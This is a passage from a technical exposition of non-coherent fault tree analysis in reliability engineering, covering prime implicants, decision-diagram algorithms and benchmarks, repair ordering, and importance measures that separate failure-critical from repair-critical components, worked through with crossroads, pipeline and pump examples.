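When any pump is down, exactly one is down in about 85% of cases, so an analysis of total failure alone would miss most of what operators deal with. Each calculation took about 0.2 seconds on an office computer of the time, even though the top event for total failure has 112,460 minimal cut sets.

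The same method gives conditional probabilities. The pumps receive their power through two main busbars, the conductors that distribute current. Contini and colleagues calculate that if exactly one busbar is out, the probability that all four pumps have failed is 0.405%, roughly 120 times as high as when nothing is known about the busbars. For this calculation, the analyst has to specify that the other busbar works.

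Maintenance rules can also require NOT gates. In another of their examples, either of two identical subsystems can protect a plant, and the rules forbid testing both at once. Let F1 and F2 mean that a subsystem has failed, and M1 and M2 that it is out of service for a test. The plant is unprotected when

(F1 OR (M1 AND NOT M2)) AND (F2 OR (M2 AND NOT M1)).

If the analyst deletes the NOT terms, M1 AND M2 becomes a cut set, although the rules forbid testing both subsystems at once. Suppose each subsystem has failed 1% of the time and is under test 2% of the time. The plant is then unprotected about 0.050% of the time, but the tree without NOT gives 0.089% if the software treats the tests as independent. The error comes from counting simultaneous tests that cannot happen, not from treating a small failure probability as zero, since the parts here are reliable.

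Contini and colleagues accept deleting working states only if the tree contains no mutually exclusive events and the parts are almost certain to work. The usual defense of the coherent approximation rests only on the second condition, so the first is a useful addition. According to *On the Exact Analysis of Non-Coherent Fault Trees* (2006), non-coherent trees remained unpopular outside event trees because analysts lacked powerful methods for them before binary decision diagrams.

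### When safety and security conflict

Safety engineers try to prevent accidents, and security engineers try to prevent attacks. The same device can help one and hinder the other. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, give the example of passwords, which protect patients' medical data but get in the way during an emergency. Their main example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. Let F mean that a fire starts, B that a burglar tries the door, and K that the lock fails to hold it shut. Then

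harm = (F AND NOT K) OR (B AND K).

On a night with a fire and no burglar, a working lock traps people, while a broken one would let them out. The broken lock causes no comparable harm that night, so widening the top event does not help. Like the isolation valve, the lock causes harm by working. If a fire and a burglary happen on the same night, harm occurs whether or not the lock works, which makes {F, B} a third prime implicant.

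Kolb and colleagues call this kind of conflict "antagonism". They define two unwanted events as antagonistic with respect to a third if at least one of the two always occurs because of the third. Taken literally, this definition is too strict even for the door example, since on most nights there is neither a fire nor a burglar. Their diagram of the conflict is more useful. It shows the same event feeding both branches of the tree, passing through a NOT gate on one of them.

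A survey of 14 methods for analyzing safety and security together found that none introduced a new construct for the interaction between the two. Many of the methods combine fault trees with attack trees, which trace an attacker's goal down to the steps needed to reach it. Some of the tree-based methods cannot currently express antagonism, although Kolb and colleagues note that adding a NOT gate would be easy.

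Building designers have long had remedies for the door. One is a bar that opens it from the inside while it stays locked from the outside, so the lock no longer traps anyone. Another is a lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds, which is a forced failure of the kind Johnston and Matthews recommend. However, Kolb and colleagues point out that an attacker can set off the fire alarm to open this lock. A tree of accidental failures would not include that attack.

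## Finding every failure combination when working components count

To use working states in design or repair, an engineer needs the full list of prime implicants, the smallest sets of failed and working states that guarantee the top event. Ordinary simplification can leave some of them out. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, in *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams*, show this with a road junction that they take from Andrews. Car A approaches a red light with car B behind it, and car C has a green light on the road they are about to cross. The basic events are:

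- A: car A does not stop.
- B: car B does not stop.
- C: car C stays put, although its light is green.

If A runs the light while C crosses, A hits C. If A stops and B does not, B drives into the back of A. The top event is therefore

accident = (A AND NOT C) OR (NOT A AND B).

A term is a group of states joined by AND. The usual rules of simplification delete repeated terms, impossible terms such as A AND NOT A, and any term that contains all of another term. None of these rules changes the expression above, so the final list would be {A, NOT C} and {NOT A, B}. But if B fails to stop and C proceeds, there is a collision whatever A does. If A stops, B hits A, and if A drives on, A hits C. So {B, NOT C} is also a prime implicant.

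The analyst can find the prime implicant {B, NOT C} by applying the consensus rule to the terms (A AND NOT C) and (NOT A AND B). Only A appears plain in one term and negated in the other, so the analyst removes A and joins what is left with AND. Engineers often call prime implicants like this one "hidden".

| A | B | C | Accident | Prime implicants that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
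| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | {NOT A, B}, {B, NOT C} |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | {NOT A, B} |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | {A, NOT C} |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | {A, NOT C}, {B, NOT C} |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

### The classical procedure

The idea of a prime implicant comes from the logician W. V. Quine. According to Coudert and Madre (1994), in *Une approche intentionnelle du calcul des implicants premiers et essentiels*, Quine showed in the 1950s that any formula is equivalent to the OR of all its prime implicants, and that its shortest form as an OR of ANDs contains nothing else. Early users wanted that shortest form, because they were designing digital circuits. At the crossroads it has two terms, so a circuit designer would be right to ignore {B, NOT C}. A safety analyst who wants every combination has to do more work:

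1. Push each NOT down to the basic events with De Morgan's laws. NOT (X AND Y) becomes NOT X OR NOT Y, and NOT (X OR Y) becomes NOT X AND NOT Y.
2. Multiply out the result into an OR of ANDs, and drop impossible terms.
3. Look for two terms that disagree about exactly one component. Remove that component, join the remaining states, and add the new term to the list.
4. Delete every term that contains the whole of another term.
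5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they produce nothing new.

The crossroads expression needs only step 3, which adds B AND NOT C. No component appears in opposite states in the new term and either of the others, so the procedure ends with three prime implicants.

De Morgan's laws come into play if the analyst wants the opposite event, as on a path of an event tree where nothing has gone wrong yet:

no accident = NOT (A AND NOT C) AND NOT (NOT A AND B) = (NOT A OR C) AND (A OR NOT B).

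Multiplying out gives four terms. One of them, NOT A AND A, is impossible, which leaves {NOT A, NOT B}, {A, C} and {NOT B, C}. This time the list is complete without the consensus rule.

The difference lies in the form of the expression. The analyst could also have written the accident as an AND of ORs:

accident = (A OR B) AND (NOT A OR NOT C).

A prime implicant guarantees the accident, so it must make both ORs true, which requires at least one state from each. Multiplying out covers every such choice, so it finds every prime implicant. Here it gives {A, NOT C}, {NOT A, B} and {B, NOT C} directly. An analyst can miss {B, NOT C} only by starting from an OR of ANDs. The drawback of starting from an AND of ORs is the length of the expansion, since twenty two-input ORs multiply out to more than a million terms before any deletions.

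Fault tree analysts adopted these methods in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Sharvia and Papadopoulos credit Worrell and Stack's program SETS (1978), a top-down algorithm by Kumamoto and Henley (1978), and work by Worrell, Stack and Hulme (1981). Kumamoto and Henley's algorithm uses dual trees, in which AND and OR gates are swapped. The simplest algorithm of the period adapted a method for finding minimal cut sets. It could miss hidden prime implicants, so Sharvia and Papadopoulos advise completing its list with the consensus rule.

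All these programs handled prime implicants one at a time. Coudert and Madre put their practical limit at about 20,000 prime implicants.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram avoids long lists by storing the structure function as a chain of yes-or-no questions. Rauzy, in *Binary Decision Diagrams for Reliability Studies*, dates the method to Bryant's work on logic circuits in 1986. The analyst first puts the components in a fixed order and then splits the expression at each one in turn. If F is the whole expression and x the first component,

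F = (x AND F₁) OR (NOT x AND F₀),

where F₁ is what remains of F when x has failed and F₀ is what remains when x works. Continuing in this way for three components gives a tree with seven questions. The program then merges identical parts and deletes any question whose two answers lead to the same place. With the order A, B, C, the crossroads needs only three questions:

```
Has A failed?
├── yes: Has C failed?
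│        ├── yes: no accident
│        └── no:  accident
└── no:  Has B failed?
         ├── yes: accident
         └── no:  no accident
```

No two paths through the diagram can occur together, so a program can add their probabilities to get the exact probability of the top event without listing any combinations.

The order of the components can greatly affect the size of the diagram. Coudert and Madre describe an expression with n pairs of variables that is true if the two members of every pair match. The diagram has 3n nodes (questions) if the members of each pair are adjacent in the order, but 3(2ⁿ − 1) if the order is bad. For ten pairs, that is 30 nodes versus 3,069. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so programs rely on rules of thumb.

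The diagram does not directly give all the prime implicants of a non-coherent tree. In the crossroads example, the two paths that lead to an accident correspond to {A, NOT C} and {NOT A, B}. No path corresponds to the third prime implicant, {B, NOT C}, because every path begins with the state of A.

Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews explain the difficulty by distinguishing three relations between a component and a prime implicant. The component is failure-relevant if the prime implicant contains its failed state, repair-relevant if it contains its working state, and irrelevant if it contains neither. A diagram with two branches at each node has no separate branch for irrelevant components, so a component on the "yes" branch may be failure-relevant or irrelevant, and one on the "no" branch may be repair-relevant or irrelevant. For example, the path on which A stops and B does not covers two cases.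 If C stays put, the accident happens only because A stopped, so A is repair-relevant. If C proceeds, the accident would have happened even if A had not stopped, so A is irrelevant.

Coherent trees do not have this problem, because no component is ever repair-relevant. A component must be irrelevant on its "no" branch, and a program can get the minimal cut sets by deleting the non-minimal paths.

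### Splitting the prime implicants at each component

Coudert and Madre solved the problem with a recursion that treats the three relations separately. Rauzy and Dutuit (1997), in *Exact and Truncated Computations of Prime Implicants of Coherent and Noncoherent Fault-Trees*, used this line of work in Aralia, a fault tree program from the University of Bordeaux. Write PI(F) for the set of prime implicants of F. It has three parts:

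- **x irrelevant:** PI(F₁ AND F₀).
- **x failure-relevant:** x joined to each member of PI(F₁) that is not in PI(F₁ AND F₀).
- **x repair-relevant:** NOT x joined to each member of PI(F₀) that is not in PI(F₁ AND F₀).

The program applies the same rule to F₁, to F₀ and to F₁ AND F₀, and continues on each until it reaches an event that is impossible or certain. An impossible event has no prime implicants. A certain event has one, the empty set, because nothing more has to happen.

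A set that leaves out x must cause failure whether x has failed or works, so it must guarantee both F₁ and F₀. The irrelevant part therefore uses F₁ AND F₀, which applies the consensus rule to two whole branches instead of two terms. The other two parts exclude any set already on the irrelevant list, because a set that causes failure without x would not be minimal with x added.

In the crossroads example, splitting at A gives F₁ = NOT C, because car A hits car C if A runs the light while C is crossing. It also gives F₀ = B, because if car A stops, it is hit only if car B does not stop. F₁ and F₀ are both true when B AND NOT C is true.

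| Relation of car A to the accident | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | PI(B AND NOT C) | {B, NOT C} |
| Failure-relevant | A joined to PI(NOT C) | {A, NOT C} |
| Repair-relevant | NOT A joined to PI(B) | {NOT A, B} |

To find PI(B AND NOT C), the program splits at B. If B has failed, NOT C remains. If B works, the event is impossible. The only result is therefore {B, NOT C}. Neither {NOT C} nor {B} is on the irrelevant list, so the exclusions remove nothing.

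In a coherent tree, the exclusions do remove something. Whenever F₀ is true, F₁ is also true, because another component failure never prevents system failure. F₁ AND F₀ therefore equals F₀, and the repair-relevant part is empty. The recursion then gives the ordinary minimal cut sets, so the analyst does not have to know in advance whether the tree is coherent.

Coudert and Madre store the prime implicants as "meta-products". Each component gets two yes-or-no variables, one for whether it appears in a given prime implicant and one for whether it appears there as failed or working. A second decision diagram built from these variables can store a very large number of prime implicants compactly.

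Coudert and Madre tested their program, Metaprime, on fault trees from aviation and the nuclear industry, against a conventional program from Dassault Aviation on the same type of workstation. For a tree with 276 basic events and 25,988 prime implicants, the conventional program took 84,383 seconds (more than 23 hours) and Metaprime took 7.6 seconds. Another tree had 109 basic events and 82 billion prime implicants. The conventional program could not finish it, and Metaprime took 0.8 seconds. Metaprime's slowest tree took 369 seconds but had only about 21 million prime implicants, so the number of prime implicants was a poor predictor of running time. These results are not specific to non-coherent trees, because Coudert and Madre treat "minimal cut" as the reliability engineers' name for any prime implicant.

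### Ternary decision diagrams and benchmark results

A ternary decision diagram adds a third branch, the consensus branch, for the case where a component's state is irrelevant. This branch leads to F₁ AND F₀. The program creates it only for components that appear in the tree both as failed and as working, since only they can produce hidden prime implicants. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews developed the method for fault trees from an idea by Sasao, and Sharvia and Papadopoulos describe a similar three-branch diagram from Beeson's 2002 thesis.

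In the crossroads example, only A appears as both failed and working. Its "failed" branch leads to C, its "working" branch leads to B, and its consensus branch leads to B and then C. The three paths that end in an accident are the three prime implicants. In larger trees, the program must also delete paths that are not minimal.

In 2009, Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, in *An Efficient Real-time Method of Analysis for Non-coherent Fault Trees*, compared this method with three others on 13 industrial trees. The trees had between 42 and 88 basic events and between 24 and 41,388 prime implicants. Zero-suppressed diagrams use separate nodes for a component's failed and working states and leave out components that a set does not contain. Labelled diagrams mark each component as appearing only as failed, only as working, or both. Adding up the results for all 13 trees gives:

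| Method | Nodes | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary diagrams | 7,474 | 2.6 |
| Zero-suppressed diagrams | 5,631 | 3.6 |
| Labelled diagrams | 17,877 | 102 |
| Meta-products | 19,938 | 14,922 |

One tree, with 63 basic events and 7,433 prime implicants, accounts for most of the last figure. It took 10,531 seconds with meta-products but 0.2 seconds with a ternary diagram. The ternary method was faster than the zero-suppressed one on 12 of the 13 trees, but only by fractions of a second.

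Meta-products came last by a wide margin, which is odd because Coudert and Madre had used them on much slower computers to find billions of prime implicants in under a second. All four methods find hidden prime implicants by combining the two branches of a component, so the gap probably depends heavily on the programming and the choice of trees. In both studies, the researchers' own method came first. The results are good evidence that complete lists can be computed in a reasonable time for trees of this size, but weaker evidence about which diagram is best in general.

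The ternary diagram also helps systems that must decide quickly, because the program can calculate the exact probability of failure from the same diagram before deleting the non-minimal paths. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews are thinking of autonomous aircraft, which could carry the finished diagram on board and use it to update the likely causes and probability of mission failure as faults occur.

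### Simplifying the tree first

Simplifying the tree before solving it can matter as much as the choice of diagram. Suppose the crossroads tree showed that A could fail to stop because the driver is asleep (D) or the brakes have failed (K). The tree would then contain D OR K on one branch and NOT D AND NOT K on the other. By De Morgan's laws these are opposites, so a program can replace them with A and NOT A, solve the smaller tree, and then restore D and K. The set {A, NOT C} becomes {D, NOT C} and {K, NOT C}, {NOT A, B} becomes {NOT D, NOT K, B}, and {B, NOT C} does not change. A program can also solve a branch separately if none of its basic events appear elsewhere in the tree.

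Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews used meta-products to analyze 16 trees, both with and without simplification. For a tree with 55 basic events, simplification cut the number of nodes from 683,695 to 10,583 and the time from 4,130 seconds to 0.86 seconds. The computer ran out of memory on two other trees unless the program simplified them first. One of these had only 67 prime implicants, so a tree with few prime implicants can still be hard to analyze.

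### How fast the list can grow

Each component can appear in a prime implicant as failed, appear as working, or be absent, so n components give 3ⁿ possible sets. In a coherent system, a component is either in a minimal cut set or not, so there are only 2ⁿ. Most of these sets cannot be minimal in the same system, but the maximum number that can be still grows at nearly these rates.

Chandra and Markowsky (1978), in *On the Number of Prime Implicants*, proved that the maximum number of prime implicants for n components lies between 3ⁿ/n and 3ⁿ/√n, up to constant factors. Chukhrov, in *Properties of Boolean functions with the extremal number of prime implicants*, still reports a gap of order √n between the known bounds. For coherent systems, the maximum is exactly the number of ways to choose half of the components, roughly 2ⁿ/√n.

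*On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014) describes the function behind Chandra and Markowsky's lower bound. In reliability terms, the system fails if at least a third of its components have failed and at least a third are working. Each prime implicant specifies one third of the components as failed and another third as working.

| Components | Prime implicants of this system | Most minimal cut sets a coherent system can have |
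|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 90 | 20 |
| 9 | 1,680 | 126 |
| 30 | about 5.6 trillion | about 155 million |

Real plants are unlikely to look like this. A tree's structure often lowers the limit, and Chandra and Markowsky also proved that an OR of k terms has at most 2ᵏ prime implicants. The exact limit is 2ᵏ − 1, which the crossroads reaches with two terms and three prime implicants. Mossé, Sha and Tan studied expressions that are an AND of ORs, as the crossroads can be, in *A Generalization of the Satisfiability Coding Lemma and Its Applications*. If each OR has at most k inputs, there are at most n × 3^(n(1 − c/k)) prime implicants for some positive constant c, so the number grows more slowly than 3ⁿ when the ORs are small.

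The list for a non-coherent tree is usually much longer than the list of minimal cut sets for its coherent approximation, and the sets are larger. In the crossroads example, the coherent approximation has only the sets {A} and {B}. Rauzy notes that if the full list would be too long, the program can truncate it during the recursion and keep only sets below a chosen size or above a chosen probability.

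The search is even harder when the timing of failures matters. *A Computational Framework for Prime Implicants Identification in Noncoherent Dynamic Systems* uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for prime implicants among only five components, which can fail at different times.

### Are hidden prime implicants real warnings?

Jahanian's objection to the extra entry in the pipeline's list applies equally to {B, NOT C}, because the other two prime implicants already cover every collision. Coudert and Madre call a prime implicant essential if it is the only one that holds in some failed state of the system. The table of the eight states shows that {A, NOT C} is the only one that holds when only A fails, and {NOT A, B} is the only one that holds when only A behaves properly. {B, NOT C} is never the only one that holds, so it is not essential.

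Rauzy goes further and doubts that most lists should include working states. On this view, failures are informative because they are rare and undesirable, while knowing that a part works is usually not informative. For (a AND b) OR (NOT a AND c), which has the same form as the crossroads expression, Rauzy says an analyst would expect the minimal cut sets {a, b} and {c}.

But a hidden prime implicant is useful to someone who cannot see or control the component it leaves out. Suppose a roadside camera can see cars B and C but not A. If B is not slowing down and C is moving, {B, NOT C} is enough to predict a collision. It also shows that no device fitted to A could prevent the collision, so a warning system would have to act on B or C. An analyst could work out {B, NOT C} from the other two prime implicants, but nobody is likely to compare every pair in a tree with thousands of entries.

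There is also a technical problem with deleting whatever looks redundant. Consider the three-component system from the table of growth rates, which fails whenever its components are not all in the same state. It has six prime implicants, and none is essential, because at least two of them hold in every failed state. The shortest complete expression keeps three, but there are two equally good choices:

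- {A, NOT B}, {B, NOT C}, {C, NOT A}
- {NOT A, B}, {NOT B, C}, {NOT C, A}

A program that printed only one of these lists would omit three combinations just as dangerous as the three it kept, so only the full list avoids an arbitrary choice.

Hidden prime implicants have one weakness as descriptions of accidents, which is that a single one can cover different kinds of accident. With B unable to stop and C crossing, A's driver can choose between being hit from behind and hitting C from the side. The set {B, NOT C} correctly shows that a collision is certain, but A's choice still matters because it determines which collision happens. If one collision is much worse than the other, the analyst needs a separate top event for it.

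Hidden prime implicants therefore add nothing to explanations of past accidents or estimates of their probability, but they are real warnings for anyone who has to act without knowing or controlling the state of every component.

Rauzy's method is a compromise that lets the analyst choose which working states are significant. Suppose a traffic engineer can hold car C with a red light but cannot influence A. Treating NOT C as significant and NOT A as insignificant turns the three prime implicants into {A, NOT C}, {B} and {B, NOT C}, and the last is redundant because it contains {B}. The shorter list shows that holding C would help if only A runs the light. It also overstates the danger slightly, since B's failure causes no accident if A runs the light too and C does not move.

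### Choosing the order of repairs

A mechanic can use a complete list of failure combinations to decide which component to repair last. Sharvia and Papadopoulos credit Beeson with this use. Suppose a catastrophe occurs when components A and B have failed and C is working. If all three are down, the mechanic should repair C last.

To apply this to the crossroads, imagine a test track on which three automated cars repeat the same maneuver, with time to repair one car between runs. All three are faulty at first. A and B both run the light, but C never moves, so there is no collision. Each prime implicant rules out a repair:

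- {A, NOT C}: do not repair C while A is faulty.
- {NOT A, B}: do not repair A while B is faulty.
- {B, NOT C}: do not repair C while B is faulty.

Of the six possible repair orders, only B, A, C is safe. Once the mechanic repairs B, only A runs the light, and C is still not moving. Once A is repaired, A and B both stop, so C can safely move again. Starting with A would cause B to hit A on the next run, and starting with C would cause A to hit C.

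The coherent approximation would be misleading here. Its list, {A} and {B}, omits C, so it gives no reason to avoid repairing C first. It also wrongly implies that the track is already unsafe when all three cars are faulty.

The restriction from {B, NOT C} follows from the other two, because B must come before A and A before C. In general, a hidden prime implicant does not change the structure function, so it cannot change which repair orders are safe. It can still prevent a mistake when information is missing, because a mechanic who knows that B is faulty but has not yet checked A can already rule out repairing C.

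Sometimes no repair order is safe. If both of the tank's pumps are down, repairing either one first makes the level drift, so the operator has to take the tank out of service or restart both pumps at the same time.

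## When making a component more reliable raises the risk

In a non-coherent system, unlike a coherent one, a more reliable part can make system failure more likely. An engineer deciding whether to buy a better part has to calculate whether it will. Unlike a mechanic choosing an order of repairs, who knows which parts are down, the engineer usually knows only how often each part fails.

For the gas pipeline, with L for a leak, V for an isolation valve stuck open, I for ignition near the leak and R for a failed relief valve, the logic was

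explosion = (L AND V AND I) OR (L AND NOT V AND R).

### The effect of a better isolation valve

Let qL, qV, qI and qR be the probabilities of the four basic events, and Q the probability of an explosion. Assume that the events are independent. The isolation valve cannot both stick and close, so the probabilities of the two combinations add:

Q = qL[qV qI + (1 − qV) qR].

The expression in brackets averages the probabilities of ignition and of a failed relief valve, weighted by how often the isolation valve sticks and how often it closes. Rearranging gives

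Q = qL qR + qV × qL(qI − qR),

so the slope of Q in qV, meaning the rate at which Q changes as qV rises, is qL(qI − qR). If ignition is more likely than a failed relief valve, the slope is positive and a more reliable isolation valve prevents explosions. If a failed relief valve is more likely, the slope is negative and a more reliable isolation valve causes explosions. In the following table, the pipe leaks with probability 0.05.

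| qI | qR | Q if the isolation valve sticks 5% of the time | Q if it never sticks | Q if it always sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001725 | 0.0005 | 0.025 |

Jahanian gives all four events a probability of 0.05, and at those values the isolation valve's reliability makes no difference to the risk. In the second row, ignition is rarer, and a perfect isolation valve raises the risk by about 4%. In the third, ignition is common and the relief valve is good, and a perfect isolation valve cuts the risk by 71%. The logic of the tree is the same in all three rows. It allows a better isolation valve to raise the risk, but whether it does depends on the probabilities.

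The graph of Q against qV is a straight line, so Q is lowest at one end. If explosions were all that mattered, the best isolation valve would be either a perfect one or none at all. Borgonovo (2012) proves in *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants* that the failure probability of any system, coherent or not, is multilinear. If the components are independent, it therefore changes linearly with each component's failure probability when the others stay the same. So improving a component cannot first lower the risk and then raise it unless something else changes too.

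### What the coherent approximation gets wrong

If the coherent approximation deletes NOT V, the calculated probability is

qL[qR + qV qI − qV qI qR],

which is too high by qL qV qR(1 − qI). With all four probabilities at 0.05, the error is 4.75%. Jahanian calls it negligible here but warns that it may be considerable in large trees. It also grows if the deleted working state is less certain. With qV at 0.5 and the others still at 0.05, the approximation gives 0.0036875, which is 47.5% too high.

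The approximation can show the risk falling when it actually rises, even though its error is usually defended as adding a safety margin. Its slope in qV is qL qI(1 − qR), which is never negative, so a better isolation valve never appears to increase the risk. In the second row of the table, replacing the existing valve with a perfect one lowers the approximate risk from about 0.00252 to 0.0025 but raises the true risk from 0.0024 to 0.0025. An engineer who relied on the approximation would have a cautious estimate of the risk but would still buy a valve that increases it.

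Errors can remain even with NOT V in the tree, because some standard shortcuts assume coherence. One is an upper bound by Esary and Proschan, which many programs use to save computing time. Jahanian shows that for the pipeline this "upper bound" is about 0.002494, which is below the true value. The shortfall is tiny here, but it would reach 25% if the isolation valve stuck half the time and both ignition and relief valve failure were certain.

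### Birnbaum's measure of importance

Engineers use importance measures to rank components and decide which to improve first. The statistician Z. W. Birnbaum introduced the best-known one in 1969. It is the probability that a component is critical, meaning that, given the states of the other components, this one determines whether the system fails. In *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, Miziuła and Navarro list equivalent ways to calculate it for a coherent system with independent components. One is to take the system's failure probability given that the component has failed and subtract the system's failure probability given that the component works. Another is to take the derivative of the system's failure probability with respect to the component's failure probability.

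In the water supply with two pumps and one valve, the valve is critical unless both pumps are down. Each pump is down 2% of the time, so the valve's importance is 1 − 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9996. A pump is critical only if the other pump is down and the valve is open, so its importance is 0.02 × 0.999 = 0.01998. A small cut in the valve's failure probability therefore lowers the risk 50 times as much as an equal cut in a pump's.

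For the pipeline's isolation valve, the subtraction gives qL(qI − qR), the same slope as before. This slope cannot be the probability that the valve is critical, because it can be negative. It is also zero when all four probabilities are 0.05, even though the valve's position still decides the outcome of some leaks. In the lecture slides *Reliability Importance Measures*, Borgonovo (2022) concludes more generally that in a non-coherent system the slope no longer equals the probability that the component is critical.

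### Failure-critical and repair-critical components

Andrews and Beeson solved this problem in 2003 by splitting the measure in two. A component is failure-critical if the system works but would fail if the component did. It is repair-critical if the system works but would fail if the component returned to work. Each has its own probability, which depends only on the other components. For the isolation valve:

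- **Failure-critical:** the pipe leaks, gas would ignite near the leak, and the relief valve works. The probability is Gᶠ = qL qI(1 − qR).
- **Repair-critical:** the pipe leaks, the relief valve has failed, and nothing would ignite near the leak. The probability is Gᴿ = qL qR(1 − qI).

If gas would ignite and the relief valve has also failed, there is an explosion whatever the isolation valve does, so it is not critical. Subtracting one probability from the other gives

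Gᶠ − Gᴿ = qL(qI − qI qR − qR + qI qR) = qL(qI − qR),

which is the slope. Beeson and Andrews, in *Calculating the Failure Intensity of a Non-coherent Fault Tree*, derive the same pair of expressions for any tree of the form (a AND b) OR (NOT a AND c), using binary decision diagrams.

The sum, Gᶠ + Gᴿ, is the probability that the isolation valve's state matters at all, and it extends Birnbaum's definition to non-coherent systems. For the three cases in the first table:

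| qI | qR | Gᶠ | Gᴿ | Sum | Difference (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002375 | 0.002375 | 0.00475 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.000475 | 0.002475 | 0.00295 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02475 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.0245 |

An engineer deciding whether to buy a better valve needs the difference. The sum is more useful to an operator, who needs to know how often the valve's position determines whether there is an explosion or a near miss. In the first row, a better valve would have no effect on the risk, but the operator still has to watch the valve.

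To calculate Gᶠ and Gᴿ, Andrews and Beeson treat the probability that a component has failed and the probability that it works as separate variables, and take the slope of Q in each. The formula for Q must come from a procedure that Inagaki and Henley published in 1980, which starts from the prime implicants. This matters for the pipeline because, with only {L, V, I} and {L, NOT V, R} in the formula, the slope in the valve's failure probability is qL qI, which wrongly includes cases where the relief valve has failed too. Including the hidden prime implicant {L, R, I}, rather than dropping it as redundant, supplies the missing factor (1 − qR).

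### Earlier and later versions of the measure

Jackson (1983), in *On the s-Importance of Elements and Prime Implicants of Non-Coherent Systems*, had already tried to extend Birnbaum's measure, using the absolute value of a component's influence on the probability of the top event. Andrews and Beeson object that it is unclear how to interpret the result, because the formula implies one calculation per component but the worked example ranks failures and repairs separately. Andrews and Beeson also checked the example by listing every critical state of its three components and adding up the probabilities, and found that Jackson's figures and ranking were wrong.

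The example has the same logic as the pipeline after a leak, with the prime implicants {V, I}, {NOT V, R} and {I, R}. If "influence" means a component's net effect, Jackson's measure for V is the absolute value of qI − qR, while the probability that V is critical is qI + qR − 2qI qR. When qI and qR are equal, the net effect is zero because the two kinds of criticality cancel out. The absolute value is no better a guide to buying parts, since it removes the sign that distinguishes helpful improvements from harmful ones.

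Becker and Camarinopoulos separated the two kinds of criticality before Andrews and Beeson did. In *Failure Frequencies of Non-coherent Structures* (1993), they used two types of criticality function, with a matching extension of Birnbaum's measure, to calculate how often non-coherent systems fail.

Later researchers disagreed about how to combine the two parts. Borgonovo's slides contrast Andrews and Beeson's sum with a difference proposed by Vaurio. In *Importances of components and events in non-coherent systems and risk models*, Vaurio (2016) actually suggests several versions, each with its own interpretation and uses. This seems right, because the sum and the difference measure different things. Vaurio's examples also show possible design problems when a component can start an accident and is also part of a safety function meant to prevent one.

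*On the Boolean extension of the Birnbaum importance to non-coherent systems* (Aliee, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2017) expresses criticality as a single logical condition, which a program can evaluate with a binary decision diagram. For the isolation valve, the condition is that the pipe leaks and exactly one of I and R is true. Its probability is qL(qI + qR − 2qI qR), the same as Andrews and Beeson's sum.

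### Counting failures that begin with a repair

Q is the probability that the system is in a failed state at a given time. For a hazardous plant, the expected number of failures over a period may matter more. Because a repair can also bring a non-coherent system down, Andrews and Beeson add a second term to the usual formula:

W(0, t) = ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ [Gᶠᵢ wᵢ + Gᴿᵢ vᵢ] du.

W(0, t) is the expected number of system failures up to time t, wᵢ is the rate at which component i fails, and vᵢ is the rate at which it returns to work. The formula multiplies each rate by the probability that the component's failure or return to work would bring the system down, adds the results for all components, and accumulates the total over time. Andrews and Beeson tested it on Jackson's example and got the same number of failures as Inagaki and Henley's longer method gives.

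The tank with a filling pump and a draining pump gives a simple illustration. A pump is failure-critical while the other pump works and repair-critical while the other pump is down. Suppose each pump fails ten times a year, is down 2% of the time and returns to work as often as it fails. The level then starts to drift

2 × (0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 10) = 20

times a year. Pump failures cause 19.6 of these and repairs cause 0.4. If each pump were down half the time, repairs would cause 10 of the 20, and a formula without the repair term would miss half of the failures.

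Beeson and Andrews (2003), in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis*, distinguish initiating events, which set off a system failure, from enabling events, which allow another event to set one off. In a leak-protection system like the pipeline's, the leak and the ignition source can start an explosion, but they regard the isolation valve and relief valve as passive safety parts whose states can only enable one. They therefore advise against using measures of initiator importance for the two valves, even though a program could calculate them.

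### Removing the dangerous condition

Andrews and Beeson apply their measure to the gas-detection system, where the top event is that the operator gets a warning but neither shutdown nor power isolation happens. The two relays, which can only be failure-critical, rank highest for total criticality. The logic unit and the alarm, which can only be repair-critical, come next with nearly equal scores.

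Their ranking uses their own availability figures, but the pattern is similar if every component has a 5% chance of having failed. Each relay then has a 4.5% chance of being failure-critical, because the other relay must have failed and the warning must get through. The logic unit and the alarm each have a 0.24% chance of being repair-critical, because both relays must have failed. Each detector has a 0.011% chance of being repair-critical, because the other detector must have failed as well as both relays.

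For the relays, Andrews and Beeson recommend making them more reliable and making the states in which they are critical less likely. For the logic unit and the alarm, they say that it is "not appropriate to reduce the availability" of a part on the grounds that it can be repair-critical, even though the slope alone might suggest that less reliable parts would be safer. They recommend timing repairs carefully and making the conditions that render the part repair-critical less likely. In this system, making the relays more reliable serves both sets of recommendations, because it also makes the logic unit and the alarm less likely to be repair-critical.

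In the pipeline, the isolation valve is repair-critical when the pipe leaks, the relief valve has failed and nothing would ignite near the leak. An engineer could follow the advice to make this condition less likely by making ignition more likely, but that would be absurd. It makes more sense to prevent leaks and relief valve failures. Preventing leaks lowers the total risk in proportion but doesn't change the sign of qI − qR. A more reliable relief valve also lowers the risk, and it can change the sign so that the isolation valve starts to help.

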